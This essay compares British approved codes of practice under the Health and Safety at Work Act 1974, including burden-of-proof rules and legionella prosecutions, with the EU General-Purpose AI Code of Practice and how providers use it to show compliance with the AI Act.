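# The EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and British Approved Codes of Practice: Proof, Signing and Departure

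## The safety duties and the codes written to support them

In safety law, a code of practice describes in practical detail a way of meeting a legal duty. Legislators tend to write safety duties in general words. For example, an employer must keep workers safe so far as is reasonably practicable, and the developer of a very capable AI model must assess and mitigate the risks it may pose. Such wording can cover machines and hazards that nobody foresaw when the law came into force, but it leaves the people who owe the duty unsure how much they must do. A code offers them a detailed answer, but the duty stays in the statute, and the code is not itself law.

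Britain has used approved codes of practice (ACOPs) to support workplace safety duties since 1974. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the country's main workplace safety regulator, approves them for particular kinds of work and hazard. The European Union now has a similar arrangement for artificial intelligence. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the EU Code), published on 10 July 2025, supports the duties that the EU's AI Act places on developers of general-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots and that other firms build into their own products.

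### The general duties in Britain

The general duties are in sections 2 to 7 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 (the 1974 Act). Section 2 makes every employer responsible for the health, safety and welfare of employees at work. The duties it lists include safe plant and systems of work, safe handling of substances, training and supervision, and a workplace that people can enter and leave safely. Section 3 adds a duty to people outside the workforce whom the business may put at risk, such as visitors, neighbours or another firm's staff. Section 4 places a duty on whoever controls premises where other people come to work.

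Section 6 concerns products. A company that designs, makes, imports or supplies an article for use at work must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that it is safe to use, clean and maintain. The company must also carry out the necessary testing and give its customers adequate information. Of all the British duties this is the nearest to what the EU now asks of AI developers, because it falls on the maker and not on the workplace. Employees have a lighter duty of their own under section 7, to take reasonable care and to co-operate with their employer. (Section 5, on noxious emissions, no longer applies in Great Britain.)

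Failing to discharge any of these duties is a criminal offence under section 33. Because the duties concern risk, a prosecutor can bring a case even if nobody has been hurt.

### What "reasonably practicable" means

Most of these duties carry the qualification "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Court of Appeal gave the standard explanation in *Edwards v National Coal Board* in 1949. The employer must weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it, and may leave the precaution out only if that sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable", which HSE treats as the same test. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for its own new staff, describes spending £1 million as obviously disproportionate if it would spare five workers bruised knees, but obviously proportionate if it would prevent an explosion that could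 kill 150 people.

For cases in between, the test can take the form of a rule. Let *C* be the cost of a precaution and *B* the money value of the harm it would prevent. In ordinary cost-benefit analysis one adopts the precaution if *B* is larger than *C*. The British test is tilted towards safety, so the employer must adopt it unless

*C* / *B* > *D*

where *D*, the disproportion factor, is greater than 1 and rises with the seriousness of the risk.

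UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's views on such calculations, works through an example. A chemical plant has 25 years of life left. An explosion there would kill 20 people, seriously injure 40 and slightly injure 200, and analysts put its likelihood at 1 in 100,000 per year. The checklist values a death prevented at £1.25 million, a serious injury at £140,000 and a slight one at £11,000. Multiplying each number of casualties by its value, by the yearly likelihood and by 25 years gives:

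- deaths: £6,250
- serious injuries: £1,400
- slight injuries: £550

The total benefit of eliminating the risk is therefore £8,200, which is the most an ordinary cost-benefit test would justify spending. Because the consequences are so grave, the checklist multiplies this figure by 10, so it might be reasonably practicable to spend up to about £82,000.

The answer is sensitive to the disproportion factor, which has no fixed value. HSE's principles for cost-benefit analysis give rules of thumb of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public, which its nuclear inspectors took from evidence to the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. On the chemical plant's figures, a factor of 2 would bring the ceiling down to £16,400 and a factor of 3 to £24,600. HSE has no formula for deciding when a disproportion becomes gross, and it notes that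 the courts have given no authoritative guidance on what should count.

The inputs are also uncertain, and UKOPA's checklist warns that they may have ranges of a factor of three or more. If the explosion were three times as likely as the analysts supposed, the ceiling at a factor of 10 would be £246,000. The law would require a £100,000 blast wall on this pessimistic estimate but not on the central one, so an employer could do the arithmetic in good faith and still not know whether the wall was compulsory.

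HSE tells its staff that the test does not require eliminating all risk, using the best controls on the market just because they exist, or meeting a standard just because a few careful firms have adopted it. Older plant may not need upgrading to modern standards if the cost would be grossly disproportionate.

In practice most employers never do a calculation like the one above. HSE decides the great majority of cases by comparing an employer's precautions with recognised good practice, which it settles in discussion with employers, trade unions and others. It reserves formal cost-benefit analysis for high hazards and for complex or novel situations. An ACOP is one written source of accepted standards. Under HSE's guide, for example, a firm that has held itself to a stricter standard may relax its precautions to the level of a relevant ACOP.

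### What the Robens Report wanted codes for

The plan to rely on codes came from a 1972 report by a committee of inquiry under Lord Robens, chairman of the National Coal Board. Around 1,000 people a year were then dying at work in Britain. *Reflections on Robens* (Ashton, 2022) describes the committee's objections to the existing law, which consisted of nine main groups of statutes and nearly 500 sets of subordinate rules. Regulations for factories, shops and offices had recently taken five years on average to get from first draft to law, and one set had taken fifteen. Despite this detail, nobody had broken a specific regulation in five out of six accidents that factories reported.

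The committee proposed a single Act that clearly stated general duties, supported by regulations and, above all, by non-statutory codes. Its members thought codes were easier to understand and change than regulations, and better at raising standards over time, whereas regulations tend to fix a minimum. They conceded that Parliament would lose some direct control and thought this unavoidable.

In its opening evidence, the Trades Union Congress rejected replacing specific legal requirements with a general duty of care. Others told the committee that codes might be hard to enforce in exactly the cases that needed strict enforcement. In the House of Commons that December, the MP J. T. Price called the substitution of codes for mandatory rules one of the report's most controversial aspects (Hansard, 1972).

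The committee had anticipated the complaint. "We are not advocating a slacker approach", its members wrote, in a passage that Ashton quotes. They reasoned that if industry dealt with more of its own problems, inspectors could concentrate on the serious ones. They also recommended that inspectors take approved codes into account and that courts admit them as evidence in enforcement proceedings. So although the report repeatedly calls the codes "voluntary", the committee never meant employers to be able to ignore them without consequence. "Voluntary" seems to describe how industry would arrive at the standards more than how freely a firm could disregard them.

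Parliament adopted most of this design, with a slightly different balance. Section 1(2) of the 1974 Act provides for regulations and approved codes to work together and replace the old law step by step, but states no preference for codes. According to Ashton, the broad general duties would not have been included in the Act without the qualification "so far as is reasonably practicable".

### How a British code gets approved

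Section 16 of the 1974 Act governs how ACOPs are made. HSE may write a code itself or use one that somebody else has prepared. It may also approve all or part of a code that an outside body, such as a trade association, has issued or plans to issue. The code must give practical guidance on legal requirements in sections 2 to 7, in health and safety regulations, or in the older safety statutes that remain in force.

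The procedure runs as follows:

1. HSE consults the government departments and other bodies that it considers appropriate, together with any that the Secretary of State (the responsible minister) has directed it to consult.
2. HSE asks the Secretary of State for consent, without which it cannot approve the code.
3. HSE issues a written notice that identifies the code, gives the date on which approval takes effect and specifies the legal provisions for which the code is approved.

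Section 16 gives Parliament no vote on a code, the loss of control that Robens had accepted. It also does not name employers' organisations or trade unions among the bodies that HSE must consult. HSE consults them only if it judges that it should or a minister directs it to, which is a weaker guarantee than one might expect in a system founded on industry regulating itself.

The third item in the notice matters in practice because an ACOP covers only the provisions it was approved for, rather than safety in general. Section 17, which governs the use of codes in criminal trials, applies only where the alleged offence concerns a provision that has an approved code.

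To revise an ACOP or withdraw its approval, HSE must again consult the same bodies, obtain the minister's consent and issue a written notice. This makes an approved code harder to change than advice on HSE's website. An employer has to follow the current version, because the Act defines an approved code as the code with any approved revisions in force at the time.

### The EU duties on AI developers

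The AI Act places its duties on the *provider* of a general-purpose model, which is the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is a copy of the Act marked up with the changes that the EU made in July 2026.

Article 53 applies to providers of general-purpose models at large. They must

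- keep technical documentation on the model, including how they trained and tested it, and give it to the authorities on request;
- give information about the model's capabilities and limits to companies that want to build it into their own systems;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content they used for training.

Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and architecture are exempt from the two documentation duties, unless the model presents systemic risk.

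"Systemic risk" is the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause across the EU, for example to public health or security. Under Article 51, a model is classed as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Because capability is hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (ten trillion trillion elementary calculations). The Commission can change this threshold as technology advances.

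A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. The provider may argue in the notification that the model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the argument insufficient, the classification stands. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as presenting systemic risk, based on other criteria.

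Article 55 gives providers in this class four further duties, the systemic-risk duties. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level. They must track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers. They must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

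These duties are at least as general as the British ones, and they give less guidance on when enough has been done. "Reasonably practicable" is vague, but it lets an employer stop when further precautions would be grossly disproportionate to the risk. Article 55 requires a provider to mitigate systemic risks but does not specify when the remaining risk is low enough. The closest equivalent to a limit is in Article 56, on codes of practice, under which a code's measures for managing systemic risk should be proportionate to the risks and take account of their severity and probability. Much more of the decision about what is enough is therefore left to the code.

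### How the EU Code came about and what is in it

Article 56 makes the AI Office responsible for encouraging and facilitating codes, but not for writing them. The Office may invite providers and national authorities to take part, and civil society groups, industry, academics and other independent experts may support the process. The AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, must aim for a code that covers at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55, with clear objectives and specific commitments or measures.

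According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), independent experts prepared the EU Code in a process open to many kinds of stakeholder. They finished about ten weeks after the Act's deadline of 2 May 2025, and the Code came out a little over three weeks before the duties began to apply. If there had been no adequate code by August 2025, the Commission could have written binding common rules itself.

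The EU Code has three chapters, each with its own authors. The Transparency chapter, which includes a standard form for documenting a model, and the Copyright chapter are for all providers of general-purpose models and relate to Article 53. The Safety and Security chapter relates to Article 55 and concerns only the few providers with systemic-risk models. It contains ten commitments:

1. Adopt a safety and security framework, the provider's overall plan for managing systemic risk, and keep it up to date.
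2. Identify the systemic risks that the model could pose. Every signatory has to consider four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.
3. Analyse each of those risks, including by testing the model.
4. Decide whether the risks are acceptable, and whether to go ahead.
5. Put safety measures in place around the model's behaviour and use.
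6. Secure the model against theft and unauthorised access.
7. Report to the AI Office on the model and on how the provider has assessed and reduced its risks.
8. Assign responsibility for systemic risk within the company.
9. Track and report serious incidents.
10. Keep further records and publish summaries where necessary.

The fourth commitment fills the gap that Article 55 leaves, largely by having the provider define its own criteria for acceptable risk, explain them in its framework and apply them to its own model. A British ACOP on machinery, for example, can often describe an adequate guard, whereas the EU Code more often describes how a company should reach and document a decision. That is probably as much as its drafters could offer in a field with so little settled practice.

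The Secretary of State consents to an ACOP. No minister did so for the EU Code, which the Commission and the AI Board assessed and confirmed as an adequate voluntary tool. The original Act also allowed the Commission to approve a code formally and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. The amending regulation of July 2026 (official text on EUR-Lex) replaced that provision with one that leaves the Commission to assess, monitor and publish its view of a code's adequacy.

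### When the EU duties apply

The duties on providers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, as the law firm Cooley notes. The Commission could not enforce them or fine providers until 2 August 2026. If a provider had put a model on the market before the duties took effect, it has until 2 August 2027 to make that model comply.

EUR-Lex's text of the July 2026 amendments leaves the three dates for general-purpose models unchanged. This is easy to miss because news of the amendments centred on delay. The delay concerns "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in certain sensitive fields or built into regulated products. The main requirements for those systems now apply from December 2027 or August 2028.

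| | British ACOP | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | HSE or an outside body | Independent experts, with the AI Office facilitating |
| Who approves it | HSE, with the Secretary of State's consent | No formal approval; the Commission assesses its adequacy, taking account of the AI Board's opinion |
| Who is covered | Everyone who owes the duties named in the approval notice | Providers that choose to sign; the Safety and Security chapter is only for those with systemic-risk models |
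| Who enforces the underlying duties | HSE, local authorities and some specialist regulators, through the criminal courts | The Commission, through the AI Office |

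## Using an approved code in a British prosecution

An employer does not commit an offence merely by ignoring an ACOP. But if a prosecutor later charges the employer with breaking the law that the code supports, section 17 of the 1974 Act changes what each side must prove. The only change to the section's wording since the original Act is the name of the body that approves codes.

### Section 17 step by step

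The section works in this order:

1. Failing to observe a code does not of itself make anyone liable to criminal or civil proceedings. The charge has to be that the defendant broke a legal duty, and that duty must have had an approved code at the time of the alleged offence.
2. The court admits in evidence any provision of the code that appears to it to be relevant to the duty.
3. The prosecution proves that the defendant failed to observe a relevant provision at a material time.
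4. The court then takes as proved the matter that the provision bears on, if it is something the prosecution would otherwise have had to prove.
5. The exception is where the court is satisfied that the defendant complied with the duty, on that matter, in some other way.

The prosecution does not have to formally prove that HSE approved the code. Unless someone proves otherwise, the court accepts that a document that looks like HSE's notice of approval is genuine, and that it applies to the code it appears to cover.

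The third step must be proved to the ordinary criminal standard, so the magistrates or jury must be sure that the defendant did not observe the code. For the fifth step, section 17 does not specify who has to satisfy the court, or to what standard. HSE's *Proving the offence*, a guide for its prosecutors, treats this step as a reverse burden, meaning that the defendant has to prove it. The defendant then has to meet only the civil standard, the balance of probabilities, by showing that its version is more likely than not.

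HSE's guide simplifies the law by treating a proven failure to follow the code as proof that the defendant contravened the legal requirement. Under the Act, the failure proves only the particular matter to which the code provision is relevant. If the defendant disputes something else, such as whether it was responsible for the building, the prosecution still has to prove that.

### A prosecution over legionella

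HSE's *Legionnaires' disease* (2013), usually known by its series number, L8, is the ACOP on controlling legionella bacteria in water systems. The bacteria multiply in water between 20 and 45 °C. People can catch Legionnaires' disease, a potentially fatal form of pneumonia, by breathing in contaminated droplets, for instance from a shower.

Only part of the L8 booklet is code. HSE prints the ACOP text in bold and its further guidance in normal type, and section 17 applies only to the bold text. That text tells whoever is responsible for a water system to

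- assess the risk of exposure to the bacteria;
- appoint a competent person to help deal with any risk that the assessment finds;
- have a written scheme for controlling the risk, if avoiding it altogether is not reasonably practicable;
- monitor whether the precautions are working.

Amey Community Limited managed the facilities at Lincoln prison, including the water system. In December 2017 a 71-year-old prisoner, Graham Butterworth, died after contracting Legionnaires' disease, and samples from his cell and nearby shower blocks tested positive for legionella. According to HSE's *Company failed to manage legionella risk as prisoner dies*, Amey had not acted on a 2016 risk assessment, had no written scheme and had not monitored water temperatures in the two months before the death. Amey pleaded guilty to breaching section 3(1), the duty to people outside the workforce. In December 2024 the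 court fined it £600,000 and ordered it to pay about £15,000 in costs.

In *Update from the HSE*, Rideout (2025), HSE's technical lead on legionella, compares these failings with the published standards. The missing written scheme was a failure to follow L8, but the monthly temperature checks come from HSG274, a separate HSE guidance document. Missing those checks would not by itself trigger section 17, so a prosecutor relying on the section would have to argue that Amey had also failed to follow L8's more general text on monitoring.

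Because Amey pleaded guilty, no court had to apply section 17 to it. If a firm in the same position denied the charge and had no alternative to show, the trial would probably go like this:

1. The prosecution proves that the firm was an employer and that the way it ran its business could affect the prisoners. L8 does not help with this.
2. It produces L8 and points to paragraph 58, which contains the bold text on written schemes. The 2013 edition was in force in 2017 and gives guidance on section 3, so the court admits the paragraph.
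3. It proves that the firm had no written scheme. This is usually easy, since an inspector will have asked for the document.
4. It argues that paragraph 58 is relevant to whether the firm exposed prisoners to a risk, which section 3 requires it to prove. If the court agrees, it takes the exposure as proved.
5. The firm can try to satisfy the court that it controlled the risk without a written scheme. Full temperature records, a routine for flushing little-used taps and staff who knew what to do about a bad reading might be enough. This firm has nothing of the kind, so the matter stays proved.
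6. The firm's last argument is that it was not reasonably practicable to do more, which it has to prove under section 40 of the Act.

Amey would have struggled at the last two steps. It had done some flushing but had no up-to-date list of the little-used outlets and dead-end pipes where water stagnates. Extensive work on the 2016 assessment's recommendations followed the prisoner's death, so it is hard to argue that the work had not been reasonably practicable before.

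In Amey's case the prosecution would hardly have needed the fourth step, because the bacteria in the showers were good evidence of a risk. The presumption may be more useful where the evidence of danger is weaker, as it may be when nobody has fallen ill. HSE's *Residents put at risk of deadly disease as company fined £900k* reports that the landlord Sanctuary Housing pleaded guilty in 2024 over the water system at a sheltered housing complex in Birkenhead, although no resident had become ill.

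A firm can have the document that a code calls for and still fail to follow the code. Sanctuary had a risk assessment produced by a contractor, but Rideout reports that it left out hose reels connected to the water supply, which can hold stagnant water, and water heaters that had no maintenance programme. HSE therefore concluded that the assessment was not "suitable and sufficient", a phrase used in both L8 and the regulations behind it.

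### The reverse burden in section 40

Under section 40, once the prosecution has established the rest of its case, the accused must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more than it did. This applies whether or not there is an ACOP.

Henderson Chambers' *The reverse burden of proof in health and safety prosecutions* (2021), a barristers' commentary, points out that section 40 is not explicit about which kind of burden it creates. Under an "evidential" burden, the defendant only has to produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. Under a "legal" burden, the defendant has to prove the point on the balance of probabilities. In a close case, where jurors think it exactly as likely as not that the employer could reasonably have done more, they must convict under a legal burden but acquit under an evidential one.

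The Court of Appeal decided in *Davies v Health and Safety Executive* (2002) that the burden is a legal one. Davies ran a plant hire firm, and a reversing JCB had crushed one of his subcontractors to death. He argued that a legal burden was incompatible with the presumption of innocence in the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that it made some inroad into the presumption, since a jury could convict him while still having a reasonable doubt, but they thought it justified. The Court of Appeal's *R v AH Ltd* (2021) summarises their reasons:

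- Employers have chosen to work in a regulated field and must accept the controls that go with it.
- The prosecution must first prove that the defendant owed the duty and fell short of the safety standard.
- The relevant facts are within the defendant's own knowledge, and in complicated cases the defendant may have the only relevant expertise.
- If the prosecution had to disprove the defence, the trial would focus on what the regulator thought the defendant should have done, when Parliament wanted it to focus on what the defendant did or ought to have done.
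- The defendant did not face imprisonment.

On the second reason, the judges in *Davies* added that proof "is not a formality", for example where nobody knows what caused an accident.

*R v Chargot* (2008) then reduced what the prosecution has to prove at that stage. Shaun Riley had died on a farm when the dumper truck he was driving overturned and buried him in its load. Nobody saw the accident, and how it happened remained unknown (*Sweet tangerine*, Solicitors Journal, 2011). *Proving it in reverse* (Horlock and Snarr, 2009) describes the question for the House of Lords as whether the prosecution had to prove only a risk of injury, or had to identify and prove the particular acts or omissions behind it.

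The Lords held that the prosecution only has to prove that the employer did not achieve the result described in section 2 or 3. *R v Chargot Ltd (T/A Contract Services) & Ors (2008)*, from the LCCSA, an association of London criminal solicitors, summarises the ruling as requiring prosecutors to do more than assert that a state of affairs existed, but not to prove specific breaches. The overriding test is whether the defendant has had fair notice of the case against it. *Lords' ruling confirms burden of proof lies with employers* (2008), in the safety trade magazine SHP, treats the decision as a ruling on cases involving injury. Where nobody has been hurt, a prosecutor may need more evidence to show a real risk.

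In the same case Lord Hope approved the result in *Davies*, though he had difficulty with some of its reasoning. He acknowledged the penalties for individuals had since increased, but did not think this made the burden disproportionate.

Defendants tried again in 2021. AH Ltd owned a nursing home where a resident had died of burns from scalding bath water, and prosecutors had charged both the company and a director. Their barristers argued that:

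- reasonable practicability is an element of the offence, which the prosecution should therefore have to prove;
- calling such offences "regulatory" is an arbitrary ground for weakening the presumption of innocence;
- HSE has ample powers to investigate, and both sides call expert witnesses on reasonable practicability in nearly every case;
- a director can now go to prison for up to two years although the jury is not sure of guilt.

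The Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal. The judges considered themselves bound by Lord Hope's approval of *Davies* and saw nothing disproportionate in section 40, but they did not answer most of these points individually. The point about HSE's powers and expert witnesses seems the strongest, because it challenges the assumption that only the defendant is well placed to prove what was practicable. As the law stands, only the Supreme Court or Parliament could change the rule.

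These cases concerned only section 40. The argument for a reverse burden under section 17 is probably at least as strong, because the prosecution must first prove a specific failure to follow the approved code, which the employer could have read before anything went wrong.

### How the two sections fit together

| Point in dispute | Who must prove it | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant owed the duty | Prosecution | Beyond reasonable doubt |
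| The defendant did not observe a relevant code provision | Prosecution | Beyond reasonable doubt |
| The matter that the code provision bears on, such as exposure to a risk | Prosecution, but the court takes it as proved once the prosecution has proved the failure to observe the code | Beyond reasonable doubt, if the prosecution cannot rely on the code |
| The defendant complied on that matter in another way (section 17) | Defendant | Balance of probabilities |
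| It was not reasonably practicable to do more (section 40) | Defendant | Balance of probabilities |

Section 17 helps the prosecution only with matters that the prosecution must prove, and *Chargot* left few of those under the general duties. If a machine has killed a worker, the death will normally be enough to show a risk, and the main dispute will be about what was reasonably practicable. Section 40 already puts the burden of proof on the defendant for that issue, so the presumption in section 17, read literally, adds little.

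An approved code adds more where the duty is not qualified by "reasonably practicable". For example, the Control of Substances Hazardous to Health Regulations (COSHH) require an employer to make a suitable and sufficient assessment before exposing its employees to a hazardous substance such as legionella. HSE tells its prosecutors that a plain "shall" in a statute imposes an absolute duty, and that it is no defence that the task was difficult or even impossible. Section 40 therefore does not apply, and the argument will be about what "suitable and sufficient" means.

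L8 answers part of that question. For complex water systems, its bold text calls for a survey of the whole site, a register of the equipment and an up-to-date diagram that includes parts temporarily out of use. Suppose an employer's assessment covers a factory's main pipework but has no diagram and omits a disused branch. Without the code, the prosecution would have to persuade the court that these gaps made the assessment inadequate. With the code, the prosecution proves the gaps, and the employer has to show that the assessment was suitable and sufficient anyway. Here section 17 comes close to turning a recommendation into a rule, because it gives precise content to vague words in the regulation.

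In cases under the general duties, a code serves mainly as evidence. Section 40 does not require prosecutors to show what measures would have been reasonably practicable, but HSE advises its prosecutors to do so during their own case because they may not get the chance after it closes. An ACOP is well suited to this because an employer who claims that a precaution was too expensive will have to explain why an official code recommends it to everyone in the same position.

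A code can also influence the penalty, since a court may consider how far the defendant fell short of the "reasonably practicable" standard. Rideout reports that in the two legionella cases, the judge put Amey's culpability at medium and Sanctuary's at high. Each fine started at £1.2 million. Mitigation reduced Amey's to £900,000, and its early guilty plea reduced it further to £600,000. Sanctuary, a very large organisation that had put many vulnerable people at risk, paid £900,000, more than Amey, whose case involved a death.

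### What following the code is worth

Each ACOP carries a standard statement of its legal status, which HSE (2024) also publishes on its website. According to the statement, readers who follow the advice "will be doing enough to comply with the law" on the specific matters the code covers. For ordinary guidance, HSE says only that they will "normally" be doing enough.

Section 17 contains no such rule. It attaches a consequence only to failing to observe a code. Parliament did not make compliance with an ACOP a defence, or tell courts to presume that a firm which followed the code had met its duty. The assurance is therefore HSE's own view of the law, and a court does not have to accept it.

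The assurance still has considerable practical value. HSE is unlikely to prosecute a firm for doing what HSE has told everyone to do, because that would be embarrassing. But HSE is not the only prosecutor. Local authorities enforce the 1974 Act in many workplaces, and the Crown Prosecution Service brought the charges against AH Ltd. A defendant might also argue that prosecuting it after such an assurance was an abuse of the court's process. That argument looks stronger against HSE than against another body, and a general statement in a booklet supports it less than a promise to a particular firm would.

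If a case reaches court, the defendant can use the code as evidence, because the second step of section 17 makes relevant provisions admissible without limiting this to the prosecution. To discharge its burden under section 40, the defendant can argue that it did what was reasonably practicable by taking the precautions in an official code. It only has to show that this is more likely than not, and it will probably succeed where the code is precise.

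Many provisions, however, are imprecise. Under L8, employers should avoid exposing people to the bacteria "so far as is reasonably practicable" and include various precautions in their scheme "where appropriate". An employer cannot prove that it followed such provisions without proving that it did what was reasonably practicable or appropriate, which is what the prosecution disputes. HSE's assurance is therefore much more useful where a code specifies a particular measure than where it repeats the language of the statute.

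The assurance covers only the matters in the code, so a landlord that followed L8 fully could not rely on it to answer a charge about scalding water or faulty wiring.

### Inspectors' notices

Employers are more likely to encounter a code during an inspection than in a trial. In 2024–25 HSE inspectors visited roughly 65 plastics factories with registered cooling towers, which can spread legionella over a wide area. Rideout reports material breaches at about 35% of them. The breaches ranged from minor to major and included inadequate risk assessments and written schemes, both of which L8 covers.

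An inspector who finds a breach can serve an improvement notice, which requires the employer to remedy the breach by a set date. Section 23 of the 1974 Act allows the notice to include directions on how to do so. The inspector may base these directions on an ACOP and may offer the employer a choice of remedies. For example, an inspector at one of the plastics factories could direct the firm to draw up a written scheme that meets L8.

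The employer can appeal to an employment tribunal, which may cancel, confirm or change the notice. Section 17 limits its presumption to criminal proceedings, so the employer can argue before the tribunal that the code's method is unnecessary without having to rebut it. But if the notice stands, failing to comply with it is a separate offence under section 33.

A notice can therefore make a code provision binding on one employer, which section 17 does not do. The employer could previously ignore the code and defend its own method later, but once it receives the notice it must meet the requirements or get them changed. An inspector who wants to allow other methods must say so in the notice.

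### Civil claims

Under section 17, failing to observe an ACOP does not by itself create civil liability. In a civil claim, unlike a prosecution, the court does not take anything as proved because of the failure. An injured worker can still use the code to interpret the law and as evidence of what a careful employer would have done.

*Ellis v Bristol City Council* (2007) is the main authority for the first use. The trial judge in that claim, which was over a slippery floor, had refused to look at the ACOP on workplace regulations. *Ellis* establishes that this was a mistake and that a court may use the code to help interpret the regulations. Lady Justice Smith warned that courts should still treat such guidance with caution, because it "may be wrong" and lacks the authority of a judicial decision. The Court of Appeal quoted her warning in full in *Broadfield v Meyrick Estate Management* (2011).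 The warning applies equally to an employer who hopes that HSE's assurance will settle a case.

In *Broadfield* the Court of Appeal used the code to decide a point of law. An accounts assistant had fallen down a steep cottage staircase that had no handrail beside the top two steps. The regulations required "suitable and sufficient" handrails, which could have meant a rail along only part of the stairs. The code recommended one on at least one side of every staircase, except where it would obstruct access. The court read the two together and held that the employer should have provided a rail at the top unless it could prove that a rail would have obstructed the route. The employer had not proved this. The claimant still lost, because the trial judge had found that she would not have been in a position to use a handrail even if one had been there.

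Both claims depended on a right to sue for breach of health and safety regulations. The Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013 amended section 47 of the 1974 Act to remove that right for most breaches from 1 October 2013. The general duties in sections 2 to 7 had never given a right to sue. Unless particular regulations provide otherwise, an injured worker must now sue in negligence and prove that the employer failed to take reasonable care. In *Broadfield* the employer had to prove that it came within the exception for obstruction. A claimant in the same position would now have to show that a reasonable employer would have fitted the rail. The ACOP would be evidence of this, rather than a guide to a duty that the claimant could enforce directly.

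The change makes *Baker v Quantum Clothing* more important, because the case concerned how far an employer accused of negligence can rely on official advice. Knitting industry workers in Derbyshire and Nottinghamshire had suffered hearing loss before 1990. Their employers had relied on a 1972 Department of Employment code that recommended a limit of 90 decibels for average daily noise exposure. The code predated the 1974 Act and was never an ACOP, so section 17 did not apply to it.

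The UK Supreme Court (2011) voted three to two to restore the trial judge's decision, which largely favoured the employers. It accepted that the code was clear official guidance that a reasonable and prudent employer could rely on until the late 1980s. It also allowed employers two more years to introduce protection, so an average employer was not liable in negligence before 1 January 1990. The Court of Appeal had allowed only six to nine months.

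Law Gazette's *Health and safety at work* reports that some larger employers, which had greater resources and had done more research, understood by 1983 that the 90-decibel limit was no longer acceptable. That knowledge made them liable even though the official code had not changed. The same reasoning would probably apply to a modern ACOP in a negligence claim. An ordinary firm could rely on the code with some confidence, but a large firm could not if its own specialists had concluded that the code was out of date.

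## Showing compliance by following the EU Code

In Britain, section 17 attaches a legal consequence to breaking an approved code but none to following one. The AI Act instead allows a provider to rely on the EU Code to show compliance, and contains no penalty or presumption aimed at a signatory that breaks the Code. But following the EU Code proves less than several lawyers and academics have suggested.

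### What Articles 53(4) and 55(2) provide

Article 53(4) applies to the duties on all providers of general-purpose models. Article 55(2) repeats it almost word for word for the systemic-risk duties. Under both:

- a provider may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance "until a harmonised standard is published";
- a provider that complies with a European harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, to the extent that the standard covers the duty in question;
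- a provider that neither adheres to an approved code nor complies with a harmonised standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess.

A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request and that the Commission then cites in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that meets one is legally presumed to have met the duty until somebody shows otherwise. A provider that relies on a code must still demonstrate compliance, and it uses the code to do so.

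No provider can yet benefit from the presumption, because there is no harmonised standard for general-purpose models. The Commission had not requested one by May 2026, according to *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a paper that presents a safety test for AI agents.

The word "until" could cause trouble if the first standard deals only with testing. Under a literal reading, its publication might end every provider's right to rely on the EU Code, even for incident reporting, which the standard would not cover. It seems more sensible to read the articles as ending reliance only for the duties that the standard covers, since they limit the presumption to those duties too. No court has had to choose between these readings.

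### How a presumption of conformity works

The presumption comes from EU product safety law. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) describes how a standard acquires it:

1. National delegations take part in drafting the standard and classify each clause as either normative, meaning that users have to meet it, or informative.
2. An annex, called the Z annex, matches the requirements in the standard with particular legal provisions. Independent consultants appointed by the Commission check it.
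3. The Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal. The legal effect comes from this citation and not from the standard itself.
4. A company that follows the cited standard can claim the presumption for the legal requirements that the standard covers. It must still comply with the law, but the burden of producing evidence shifts to whoever doubts that it has.

Suppose a future standard called for 200 hours of adversarial testing by outside experts before a model's release. A provider that could prove the 200 hours would be presumed to have met the part of Article 55 that the standard covered. If the Commission thought the testing inadequate, it would have to show that the provider had breached the Act despite meeting the standard. If the same figure appeared only in the EU Code, the provider's records would be evidence of compliance, which the Commission could weigh against other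 evidence, including its own view of what state-of-the-art testing involves.

The EU Code has no Z annex. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, which reproduces the text, shows that the Transparency and Copyright commitments name the duties they support. But the ten safety and security commitments do not match the four duties in Article 55 one to one, so it is often harder to tell which part of the law a measure helps to prove compliance with.

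### Duties that the EU Code does not cover

A provider can follow all three chapters of the Code and still break the AI Act. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat adherence as a way of showing compliance with Articles 53(1) and 55(1). Those articles do not cover the duty to notify the Commission of a systemic-risk model, or the duty of most providers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it.

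Even within Article 53(1), the Code's commitments do not cover the public summary of training content, for which the Commission has issued its own template. A signatory that did not publish the summary could not defend itself by showing that it had followed the Code.

The Copyright chapter is also limited to helping a provider show that it has the copyright policy the AI Act requires. Its measures do not affect compliance with copyright law itself. If a publisher sued over the use of its books in training, the provider would still have to defend itself under that law. The Commission's guidelines likewise apply only to the AI Act, not to other EU laws, including those on liability.

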